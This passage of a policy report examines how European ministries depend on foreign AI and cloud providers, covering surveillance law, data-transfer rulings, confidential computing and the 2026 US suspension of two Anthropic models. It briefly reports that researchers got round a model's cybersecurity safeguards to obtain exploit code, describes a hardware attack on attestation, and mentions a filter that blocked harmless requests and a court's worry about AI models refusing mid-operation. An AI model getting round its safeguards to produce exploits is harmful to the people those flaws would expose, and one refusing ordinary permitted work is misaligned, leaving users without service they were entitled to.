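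Congress is likely to revive the programme in some form. Sledge (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew it before the year ends, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups are holding out for reforms. Some members hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. The main reform under discussion would require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' communications. It would not protect people outside the United States, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out.

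A foreign government ministry would also gain little if Congress did nothing. The agencies would generally have to go back to seeking individual orders, which require probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. FISA defines a foreign power to include a foreign government and any part of it, so a defence ministry already meets that part of the test. The agencies would have more paperwork and could probably follow fewer targets. In June two Republican committee chairs also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

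### European rules on sending data abroad

European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because of these American powers. Under the GDPR, an organisation may transfer personal data outside the European Economic Area only on certain grounds. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without one, the organisation normally needs a safeguard under Article 46, such as the standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that the Commission has approved.

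After Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, challenged Facebook's data transfers to the United States, the EU Court of Justice annulled the first EU-US transfer arrangement, Safe Harbour, in 2015. On 16 July 2020, in Schrems II, it annulled the second, Privacy Shield (Wery, 2020, *Le privacy shield est annulé par la Cour de justice !*). The court found that American surveillance, including under Section 702, was not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it before an independent court. It left the standard contractual clauses in force, but organisations that use them must check whether the other country's authorities could override the contract. If so, they must add effective protections or stop the transfer.

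The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 10 July 2023. It applies only to American companies that join it and promise to follow its rules, and more than 3,700 had done so by November 2026. It relies on a 2022 executive order that limits intelligence collection to what is necessary and proportionate. The order also set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. A later president could change or withdraw the order without asking Congress.

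Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new framework. He argued that the review court is not independent and that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025, according to Wery (2025) in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. It judged the framework on the facts of 2023, when the Commission adopted it, so the ruling does not assess current American oversight. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, and Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported on 19 November that the appeal was still pending. In 2026 Latombe also chaired a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, according to the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026).

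Another dispute concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American regulator that enforces companies' promises under the framework. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause. Schrems's organisation, noyb, responded with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. In July the EDPB asked the European Commission to review the framework, whose text refers to the FTC's independence. A Commission official told a conference in November that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side, not government access, and does not affect the other transfer tools. Duball notes that Schrems was preparing a new challenge on this ground but had not yet filed it.

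The Commission official's distinction is fair, within limits. A ministry worries less about whether a company breaks its advertising promises than about whether the American government can read its files. Latombe's appeal is about that government access, so it is probably the greater threat to a ministry that relies on the framework. If the court annuls the framework, ministries may have no time to adjust, since the court allowed no grace period in 2020.

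### The assessment a ministry has to make

If the provider belongs to the framework and its membership covers the service, the ministry can rely on the adequacy decision and need not assess American surveillance law itself. Otherwise it must do so before it sends anything. The EDPB set out the method in recommendations that followed Schrems II. For the welfare files the work would run roughly as follows:

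1. List every place outside the European Economic Area where the text could go. This includes the data centre that runs the model, the abuse-monitoring logs, any network firm that decrypts the prompts, and support engineers who can log in from elsewhere.
2. Identify the legal ground for each transfer.
3. If the ground is a contract, examine whether the other country's laws and the actual practice of its authorities would undermine it.
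4. Add technical or contractual protections where they would, and give up the transfer if none is effective.
5. Repeat the exercise when the law or the service changes.

If the Irish subsidiary of an American company processes the files in Ireland and nobody elsewhere can access them, the EDPB's guidance does not count this as a transfer merely because the parent is American. Keeping the data in Ireland therefore simplifies the paperwork, but the ministry still has to consider the risk. Article 28 allows it to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and a processor that might have to obey a foreign order in breach of EU law may fall short.

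A ministry that relies on the framework would be wise to make the assessment anyway and keep it on file, so that if the framework is annulled, it knows within days which services it must stop.

### Two supervisors, two answers

In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, found that the European Commission had not specified clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect through Microsoft 365 and for which purposes. It also found that the Commission had not ensured adequate protection for data leaving the EU. It ordered the Commission to stop, by 9 December 2024, transfers to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision.

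The EDPS closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission had specified the data and purposes, restricted transfers to a defined list of countries and recipients, and agreed new terms with Microsoft on disclosures and on notifying the Commission about them. The Commission kept the software, which is encouraging for a ministry that wants to use an American service. But the Commission has more bargaining power than most ministries, and it still needed more than a year to fix the problems. An American judge is also free to disregard the disclosure terms between Microsoft and the Commission.

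In November 2025 privatim, the conference of Swiss data protection officers, adopted a resolution on public bodies' use of online software from large international providers. Privatim considers such software inadmissible in most cases for sensitive personal data or data under a legal duty of confidentiality, unless the public body encrypts the data itself and the provider has no access to the key. Its reasons included the US CLOUD Act, the providers' ability to change their terms unilaterally, and the difficulty for a Swiss authority of checking what a global company and its chain of subcontractors do.

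A privatim resolution is not binding, but privatim's members are the officers who supervise the cantons and communes. Taken literally, the resolution would exclude nearly every hosted language model for the welfare files, because the provider has to decrypt the prompt. A ministry that has satisfied the EDPS's test might still fail privatim's, because the EDPS looked at whether the Commission controlled its contract and data flows, whereas privatim asked whether the provider could read the data at all.

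### When a court stops the deletion

A lawsuit that has nothing to do with the ministry can also disrupt the arrangements. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted and data that privacy laws would have required the company to erase.

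The order affected people with free and paid personal accounts, small teams, and API customers on the standard terms. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for universities, or API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement. OpenAI objected and said only a small legal and security team could access the stored data. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025.

If a ministry had been on OpenAI's standard API terms, its logs would have been kept indefinitely instead of for 30 days, and it could not have enforced the deletion clause in its processor contract. The ministry could have avoided this by negotiating zero retention beforehand, because the judge's order did not apply to zero-retention customers, whose data was never stored. A future order might be broader and require the company to start storing data.

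### Chinese law and the DeepSeek app

In January 2025 the chat app from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became one of the most downloaded in the world. Under its privacy policy, the company stored users' data, including prompts, on servers in China. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The law has no counterpart to the American warrant, and a Chinese company that wanted to refuse could not appeal to an independent court.

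Several governments restricted the service in 2025:

- Italy's Garante ordered DeepSeek on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data, after the company had replied that European law did not apply to it.
- Taiwan barred government agencies from using the service.
- Australia ordered its federal bodies on 4 February to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices.
- Several South Korean ministries, including the defence ministry, blocked access.
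- The Czech government banned the service in the state administration in July.

South Korea's data protection authority later found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to a company in the ByteDance group without users' consent. This is firmer evidence than most of the other bans had, but it concerns disclosure to a company, and no government has published proof that Chinese intelligence obtained prompts from the app.

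The comparison with American providers is uncomfortable for European governments because Chinese and American agencies can both compel companies to help them, and neither country gives a foreign ministry much protection from intelligence collection. But the American system has safeguards that the Chinese one lacks, including judges, published statutes and statistics, and companies that challenge their own government in court, as Microsoft did over the Dublin emails. Europe also has an adequacy decision for the United States and none for China. These differences justify treating American and Chinese services differently for a welfare file. They are a weaker argument for doing so with the logistics reports, where the security authority also has to consider whether the other state is an ally. The bans concerned the app and the online service; a Chinese open-weight model on the ministry's own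 machines sends nothing to China.

### Why encryption helps less than it does with storage

When a provider only stores files, a ministry can encrypt them before uploading and keep the key, so the provider can hand over only scrambled data in response to a warrant. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the CLOUD Act gives investigators no new power to make companies decrypt data.

A hosted language model can't work this way, because it has to compute on readable text. Encryption during transport and in storage still protects the welfare file from thieves and wiretappers. In its recommendations after Schrems II, the EDPB concluded that it could not envisage an effective technical measure for cloud services that need unencrypted data, if the foreign authorities' powers go beyond what is necessary in a democratic society. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but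 it is far too slow for large language models.

Confidential computing narrows the gap. The processor sets aside a sealed area, and encrypts everything that leaves it for the server's main memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Recent Nvidia graphics processors, which do most of the work in running a model, offer a similar mode. A request would proceed in these steps:

1. The sealed area starts and the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software inside it.
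2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer has certified. This step is called attestation.
3. The ministry's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version.
4. Only if they match does it send the prompt, encrypted so that only the sealed area can open it.
5. The model runs inside and returns an encrypted answer.

The cloud company's administrators can't read the text, even with full control of the server. If an American court served the company with a warrant, it could hand over only encrypted data and records such as the time and size of each request. The company could change the software to copy prompts, but that would change the fingerprint, and the ministry's software would refuse to connect.

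For this to work, someone the ministry trusts must have inspected the software that the fingerprint identifies, because a program inside the sealed area can read every prompt and could write it to a log. Inspection is feasible with an open-weight model and published code, but with a closed model the ministry would have to trust the developer or an auditor. The abuse monitoring that providers value must also run inside the area or not at all. The ministry must also trust Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies, because they certify the keys that attestation relies on.

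The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025 security researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory chips, using a device they built for less than $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from an Intel system and showed that an attacker with such keys could also deceive customers about Nvidia's graphics processors. On an AMD system they recovered cryptographic keys from software running inside the sealed area. The attack requires physical access to the server, and the manufacturers do not promise protection against that. Outside hackers will rarely have such access, but the company that owns the data centre always does. With confidential computing, reading a prompt therefore takes a deliberate physical attack on a particular machine instead of a routine database query. That is a considerable improvement for the welfare files,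 but a security authority would be unlikely to accept it as the only protection for the logistics reports.

### How likely is a demand?

The companies' own figures suggest that few public bodies have been affected. Microsoft told the French Senate that no European company had been affected in recent years. Amazon's cloud division says that, since it began reporting the figure in 2020, it has not given the US government any content that businesses or governments stored outside the United States. These statements are most informative about criminal warrants, and a secrecy order can delay notice to a customer. American law lets companies publish only broad ranges for intelligence demands, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that there were none.

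The American powers are also less unusual than European debates suggest. The U.S. Department of Justice lists France, Ireland, Spain and Denmark among the countries that claim authority to make companies hand over data stored abroad. The EU's e-evidence regulation, which began to apply in August 2026, goes further by letting a judicial authority in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data, usually within ten days, wherever the data are stored. A ministry that moved its files from an American to a French provider would still be exposed to foreign orders, though from states bound by the GDPR and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

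Choosing a European company does not necessarily put the files beyond American reach either. According to the department, US jurisdiction extends to foreign companies with sufficient contacts in the country, and a court is more likely to find such contacts the more a company directs its business there. Mistral, the French model developer, has an American office and American customers, so it may well fall under US jurisdiction. In a comparable Canadian case, an Ontario court in 2025 upheld an order requiring the French cloud company OVH, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to produce customer data stored in France, Britain and Australia, although French law restricts such disclosures. A small domestic operator without business abroad would be harder for foreign courts to reach.

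None of this matters for the leaflet, because the ministry intends to publish it. For the welfare files, an American demand is improbable, and a European court or supervisor is more likely to declare the ministry's transfers unlawful. The ministry can reduce both risks with zero retention, processing in Europe and, where the provider offers it, confidential computing. But a foreign intelligence service has an obvious interest in the logistics reports, the ministry would not learn of a demand for them, and no statistics could reassure it. If the troops serve under NATO command, the US government may already have much of the information, but the ministry would want to decide for itself which reports to share.

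## Finding out who can cut off the service

The US government has legal powers that can stop the service altogether, whereas an American warrant for a welfare file would leave the ministry's summariser running. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from the two strongest models Anthropic offered, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

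Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public, with automatic filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the testers who tried to defeat the safeguards before the release.

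Amazon researchers then found a way round them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required an export licence before Anthropic gave any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working.

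Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the cause was a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and objected that the flaws found this way were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release a new one. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models,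 but through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to the administration, the company failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. But the *New York Times* later reported that some of the officials involved had come to regard the document that caused the alarm as misleading. A European ministry could not have judged who was right, and a correct judgement would not have restored its access.

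Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls, and Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The list covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

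| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Listed American companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated over foreign partners |

Fable 5 returned after 19 days, first on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic could re-enable it there. A new filter blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped harmless requests more often during routine programming and passed them to Opus 4.8. Because the filter changed how the model behaved, a ministry that had tested it in its first three days would have had reason to test it again.

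*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick set conditions for lifting the controls. Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and cooperate with it on future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these conditions or if circumstances changed.

Lawyers doubted that Lutnick had the power to impose the export controls. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. A bill before Congress would grant the authority that Lutnick apparently assumed he already had. One customer, with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled. But few courts would have reached a judgment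 within 19 days, so even a customer with a good case could have gone without the service.

### Whether Europe was the target

European politicians quickly called the order a "kill switch". Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who is challenging the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, said it disproved the claim that Washington would never order such a disruption. French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left drew similar conclusions, and the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the suspension as the threat come true. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model. In a milder response, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged the security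 concerns but said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

The legal scholar Christakis disputes the kill-switch reading in *The Anthropic episode* (2026). Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for everyone, and they seem to have been content when Americans lost it too. Christakis thinks they singled out foreigners because the strongest law they could use immediately was export control, which applies only to foreigners. The main alternatives fitted badly, since the law behind economic sanctions requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to taking a product off the market.

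This account is convincing for 12 June but fits 26 June less well, because by then the government was choosing who got Mythos 5 back. Chatham House noted in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that every organisation the government chose was American. Cyber defenders in allied countries were still waiting. Christakis agrees that the dependence is real, and he calls nationality a poor filter because it kept out a French engineer protecting a power grid but not an American criminal.

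The motive matters to a ministry because it affects what the next order would cover. An order prompted by fear of what a particular model can do would probably hit only the newest and strongest models, so an official drafting a leaflet could switch to an older one from the same company. An order meant to put pressure on a government could cover every American service that government uses. The June 2026 order was of the first kind. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told Anthropic at a hearing in July that the transatlantic partnership was perhaps "not as solid as we always expected it". Anthropic's representative replied that the company was working with the US government on a framework that would make access more predictable.

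### The prosecutor's email account

An earlier case, at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, was closer to political pressure. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with sanctions that named the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies risk prosecution if they provide services to someone under sanctions.

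In May 2025, Quell reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Her sources were court staff. British banks had also blocked his accounts. According to Heise's *Criminal Court*, a summary of the AP's reporting, other suppliers had cut back their work for the court because they feared the American authorities, and the court was almost paralysed.

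Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* and Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. His denial is compatible with the AP story, because the court could have kept its service while Khan lost his account. A Microsoft executive later told a committee of the British parliament that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off Khan's email. Microsoft then asked the committee to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Who disconnected the account remains disputed, but nobody disputes that Khan lost it because of the sanctions.

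The International Criminal Court decided to replace its Microsoft software with openDesk, an open-source office suite developed for the German public administration. When Scottish Legal News reported this in *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*, the US government was thought to be considering sanctions on the entire court.

A supplier in a case like this may cut off a customer without being ordered to, because the sanctions make it dangerous to continue and each company's lawyers decide how careful to be. This is a remote possibility for the welfare ministry, but a justice or defence ministry that might arrest or investigate an American ally's leaders has more reason to plan for it.

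### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Buying from a domestic company would have protected the ministry from both events, but the ministry would still depend on that company. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, faced this problem with Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, and the company refused.

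Anthropic excluded the weapons because it considered today's AI too unreliable to control them, and the surveillance because it considered it a violation of fundamental rights. It later added that military decisions were for the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not particular operations. Hegseth thought a contractor should not be able to restrict what the armed forces may lawfully do. On 27 February he declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). A formal order on 6 March gave the department up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

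Two courts have since disagreed, partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's views, and she also blocked the government-wide ban. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest that it really feared sabotage, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear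 the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. On that date Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, since it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

In this case the customer ended the relationship. Anthropic did not switch anything off, and it said its two exceptions had not held up the military's use of its models. But Hegseth's worry would apply to any defence ministry that relies on a hosted model, domestic or foreign, because the company writes the terms of use and trains the model to refuse certain requests. The richest military in the world allowed itself 180 days to replace one supplier's model, so a smaller ministry should not expect to do it quickly.

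### Four ways to lose a service

A government order or a supplier's decision can cut off a hosted model, and these cases attract headlines. Users can also lose access because the developer retires the model or the connection fails.

| How the service ends | Example | Usual warning | What is likely to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | None | Models and suppliers that the order does not cover |
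| Supplier's decision | New terms that the customer cannot accept | Whatever the contract provides | Other suppliers' models |
| Retirement of a version | OpenAI's removal of older models from ChatGPT in August 2025 | Often months for business customers | The newer version |
| Lost connection | A unit whose satellite link an enemy is jamming | None | Software on machines the unit has with it |

A government order to cut off a service can also come from the user's own country. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT within days in 2023, and it would have had the same authority over an Italian model.

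Retirement is the most predictable of the four and the most likely to affect the welfare files. Developers withdraw old versions because each one occupies expensive hardware. The replacement is usually better on average, but it may summarise files differently. Suppose the old version listed every disability in a file and the new one lists only those classed as relevant. The caseworkers' sample checks and the impact assessment would then describe a system the ministry no longer uses, and it would have to repeat much of that work on the supplier's timetable.

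The logistics reports are most exposed to a lost connection. A hosted model needs a working link for every request, and an enemy will attack links first. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat disabled the modems of thousands of customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. A national data centre would not help a brigade that could not reach it. The brigade needs either a model on a machine in its own headquarters, perhaps a small one on a laptop, or staff who can do the work without one.

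### Interchangeable models and a tested fallback

A ministry can prepare for most of these losses by making the model a replaceable part. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies after the June order, starts with finding every system that calls the model. This is harder than it sounds, because some products choose a model automatically or move to the newest version without asking. The firm also warns against switching to a substitute before checking it against the organisation's data-handling rules and other legal duties. For the welfare job, the preparation might look like this:

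1. List every application that sends text to a model, including office software whose supplier does so in the background.
2. Route all of them through one piece of software that the ministry controls, so that its staff can change the model in one place.
3. Choose a second model and complete the processor contract and the impact assessment for it in advance.
4. Keep a set of invented or properly protected test files, and run both models on it whenever either changes.
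5. Have caseworkers use the second model for a day every few months, and practise a day with no model at all.

The last step matters because a fallback that nobody has used may fail in ways that the ministry can't foresee from documents. Prompts that staff have refined for one model often work worse with another, and a long case file may exceed the second model's text limit. Searching files by meaning depends on a separate model that converts them into numbers, and numbers from different models can't be compared. If the ministry loses that model, this search stops working until it has converted every file again with another model.

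The second model also has to be independent of the first. On 12 June 2026 an Anthropic customer could move to Opus 4.8 because the order named only two models. An order against the whole company would have cut off Opus 4.8 too. Moving to another American company would also have carried some risk, since OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners that same month at the US government's request. Two American suppliers are enough for the leaflet, but the fallback for the logistics reports should be one that no foreign government can withdraw.

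The British government took up the idea of a replaceable model in December 2026 with a £3.1 million contract for a "Sovereign Harness". A harness is the software around a model that prepares its prompts, connects it to files and other tools, and handles its answers. A government that controls the harness can change the model more easily. A strong model costs far more than £3.1 million to train, so the government would still have to get one from elsewhere.

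### What a copy of the weights secures

An open-weight model on an organisation's own machines is the most dependable fallback. The developer can't retire the version in use or change its behaviour overnight, and an order like Lutnick's would not have stopped the Dutch defence ministry's DefGPT.

The ministry has to keep its own copy of the model file. Hugging Face, the most popular site for open-weight models, belongs to an American company, and a model might no longer be available there on the day of a crisis. The ministry also needs a copy of the software that runs the model, suitable hardware, and people who have started the system before.

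Even a ministry that runs a model on its own servers depends on others for the hardware. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design nearly all the processors that run large models outside China, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Poland, Austria and Switzerland. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, but a later government could write another. Under such a rule, chips the ministry already had would keep working, and Nvidia says they contain no kill switch. But the ministry could have trouble replacing broken cards or adding enough to serve twice as many staff. Spare cards bought in advance would cover failures for a few years but leave little room for growth.

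Updates and support can stop as well. Chips need driver software from their manufacturer, including security fixes, and American sanctions could make it illegal for American engineers to help. The ICC's suppliers held back before anyone had sanctioned the court itself. The model also becomes outdated, since its weights contain nothing about events after its training, and a ministry that can't get a newer one falls further behind each year. This is tolerable for a summariser, because the facts are in the file and a model that did the job well in 2026 should still do it in 2029. But an old model could soon be close to useless for finding flaws in software, the work for which allied defenders wanted Mythos 5, if attackers have a new one.

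Public buyers need different amounts of this protection for different jobs, and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would give them a common scale for deciding how much to pay for. The scale would not produce a European substitute for Nvidia's chips, so even a defence ministry that runs everything itself should ask how long its machines would last without new parts.

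## Setting the level of independence a job requires

A ministry's tender has to name conditions that a supplier either meets or fails, and the evidence that would show which, because every bidder will promise "no foreign control" if that is all the ministry requires. The European Commission drafted such conditions in its proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), published on 3 June 2026. European companies' share of the EU cloud market had fallen from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and three American companies held over 70%. The Commission argued that the "sovereign" editions those companies had begun to sell still left customers exposed to foreign law and disruption.

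CADA is not law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve it. Its rules would apply only a year after entering into force, so they are unlikely to bind any ministry before 2028, but a ministry buying a model today can already use its tests.

### The four assurance levels

CADA would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contain the tests, which come to roughly this:

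| Test | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company seat | Provider in the EU | Provider and direct subcontractors in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Machines | In the EU, unless the customer requires otherwise | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| Data | In the EU, unless the customer requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data in the EU without exception |
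| Staff | Support from outside the EU possible, with safeguards | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires them | EU citizens, with security clearance for classified work where appropriate | As level 3 |
| Foreign owner | Allowed | Allowed, if neither the owner nor its government can reach the data or disrupt the service | Not allowed, except from countries the Commission has approved | Not allowed |
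| Foreign software | No specific test | Remote interference blocked, security-relevant code audited, migration plan ready | As level 2 | No foreign control over how the software develops |
| Cybersecurity certificate | None, but state-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |
| First check | Provider's own assessment | Independent audit, reviewed every year | As level 2 | As level 2 |

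A service must pass every test at its level and at the levels below, so excellent security cannot make up for ownership that fails a test.

One of the level 1 tests would probably exclude Chinese companies, though the level otherwise looks easy for foreign companies to meet. A foreign-controlled provider must show that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reports since 2021. The United States has no general requirement of this kind, so a European subsidiary of Microsoft or Amazon could reach level 1 by keeping its machines and its customers' data in the EU. Level 1 has no requirement that addresses the CLOUD Act.

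Level 2 does address foreign law, but its effect depends heavily on how strictly auditors read it. A provider with an American parent would have to show that it had prevented foreign access to customer data, and that nobody could make it apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. Read literally, this would exclude most American-owned services. An auditor might still accept an American-owned archive if only the customer held the encryption keys. Level 2 would be harder for an American-owned summariser to meet, because the summariser has to read the prompts.

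At level 3 the owner must be European, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country. To be approved, a country must meet six conditions, which include having an EU adequacy decision on data protection, having no power to make a provider cut off its customers, and keeping its market open to European cloud companies. The United States seems to fail, since its government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Japan, Switzerland and Britain, with which the Commission discussed its plans, look like stronger candidates.

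Level 4 also requires the provider to show that no foreign company or state controls the software's design, maintenance and future development. Even open-source code could fail this test if a foreign company sets the project's priorities.

The annexes suggest what evidence an auditor should request for levels 2 to 4. Payroll records and timesheets can show that staff work in the EU. To find out who controls a company, the auditor traces the shareholders up to the ultimate owners, then checks who appoints the board, who can veto strategic decisions, and whether loans or commercial contracts give an outsider influence. A ministry could already ask for the same documents in a tender.

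The national authority where the provider has its main establishment then decides whether to recognise the service. Authorities in other member states have 60 days to object, and the Commission can settle disputes. Only the authority in the country of main establishment can enforce the rules, much as under the GDPR's one-stop shop, so Ireland and Luxembourg would probably supervise several of the largest American providers.

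### How the levels apply to a language model

Under the proposal, remote access to an AI system counts as a cloud service, so a hosted model used by a public body would need a recognised level, just as hosted email would. But the definition excludes the AI system itself and its underlying model. Auditors would examine the machines, the staff, the owner and the surrounding software, but the weights could come from anywhere. As far as this definition goes, a French company that served a Chinese open-weight model from a data centre in Lyon could reach level 3.

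When authorities buy innovative cloud services and AI systems, they would have to give bidders credit for European technology, including European models. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, and the credit must not decide who wins the contract.

To check that nobody uses customers' data to train a foreign AI system, auditors can also request documentation of the model's version and its training and validation sources. A provider running gpt-oss-120b could not fully supply this, because the model's training sources are secret. But the list of evidence is only indicative, so an auditor could accept contract clauses and data-flow diagrams instead.

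Level 4 is a bigger problem for language models. The tests exclude hardware, so American chips do not disqualify a service. But they include software, and Nvidia controls the development of the drivers and programming tools its chips depend on. On a literal reading, no service that runs its model on Nvidia chips could reach level 4. The Commission could avoid this by treating drivers as part of the hardware, or by amending the tests, which it would have to review at least every 18 months.

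A model that a ministry runs on its own machines appears to fall outside the levels. The duties concern cloud services, and a ministry is not buying a service when it runs a server for its own staff, as the Dutch defence ministry does with DefGPT. This is an inference from the definitions, since the articles do not expressly address the case.

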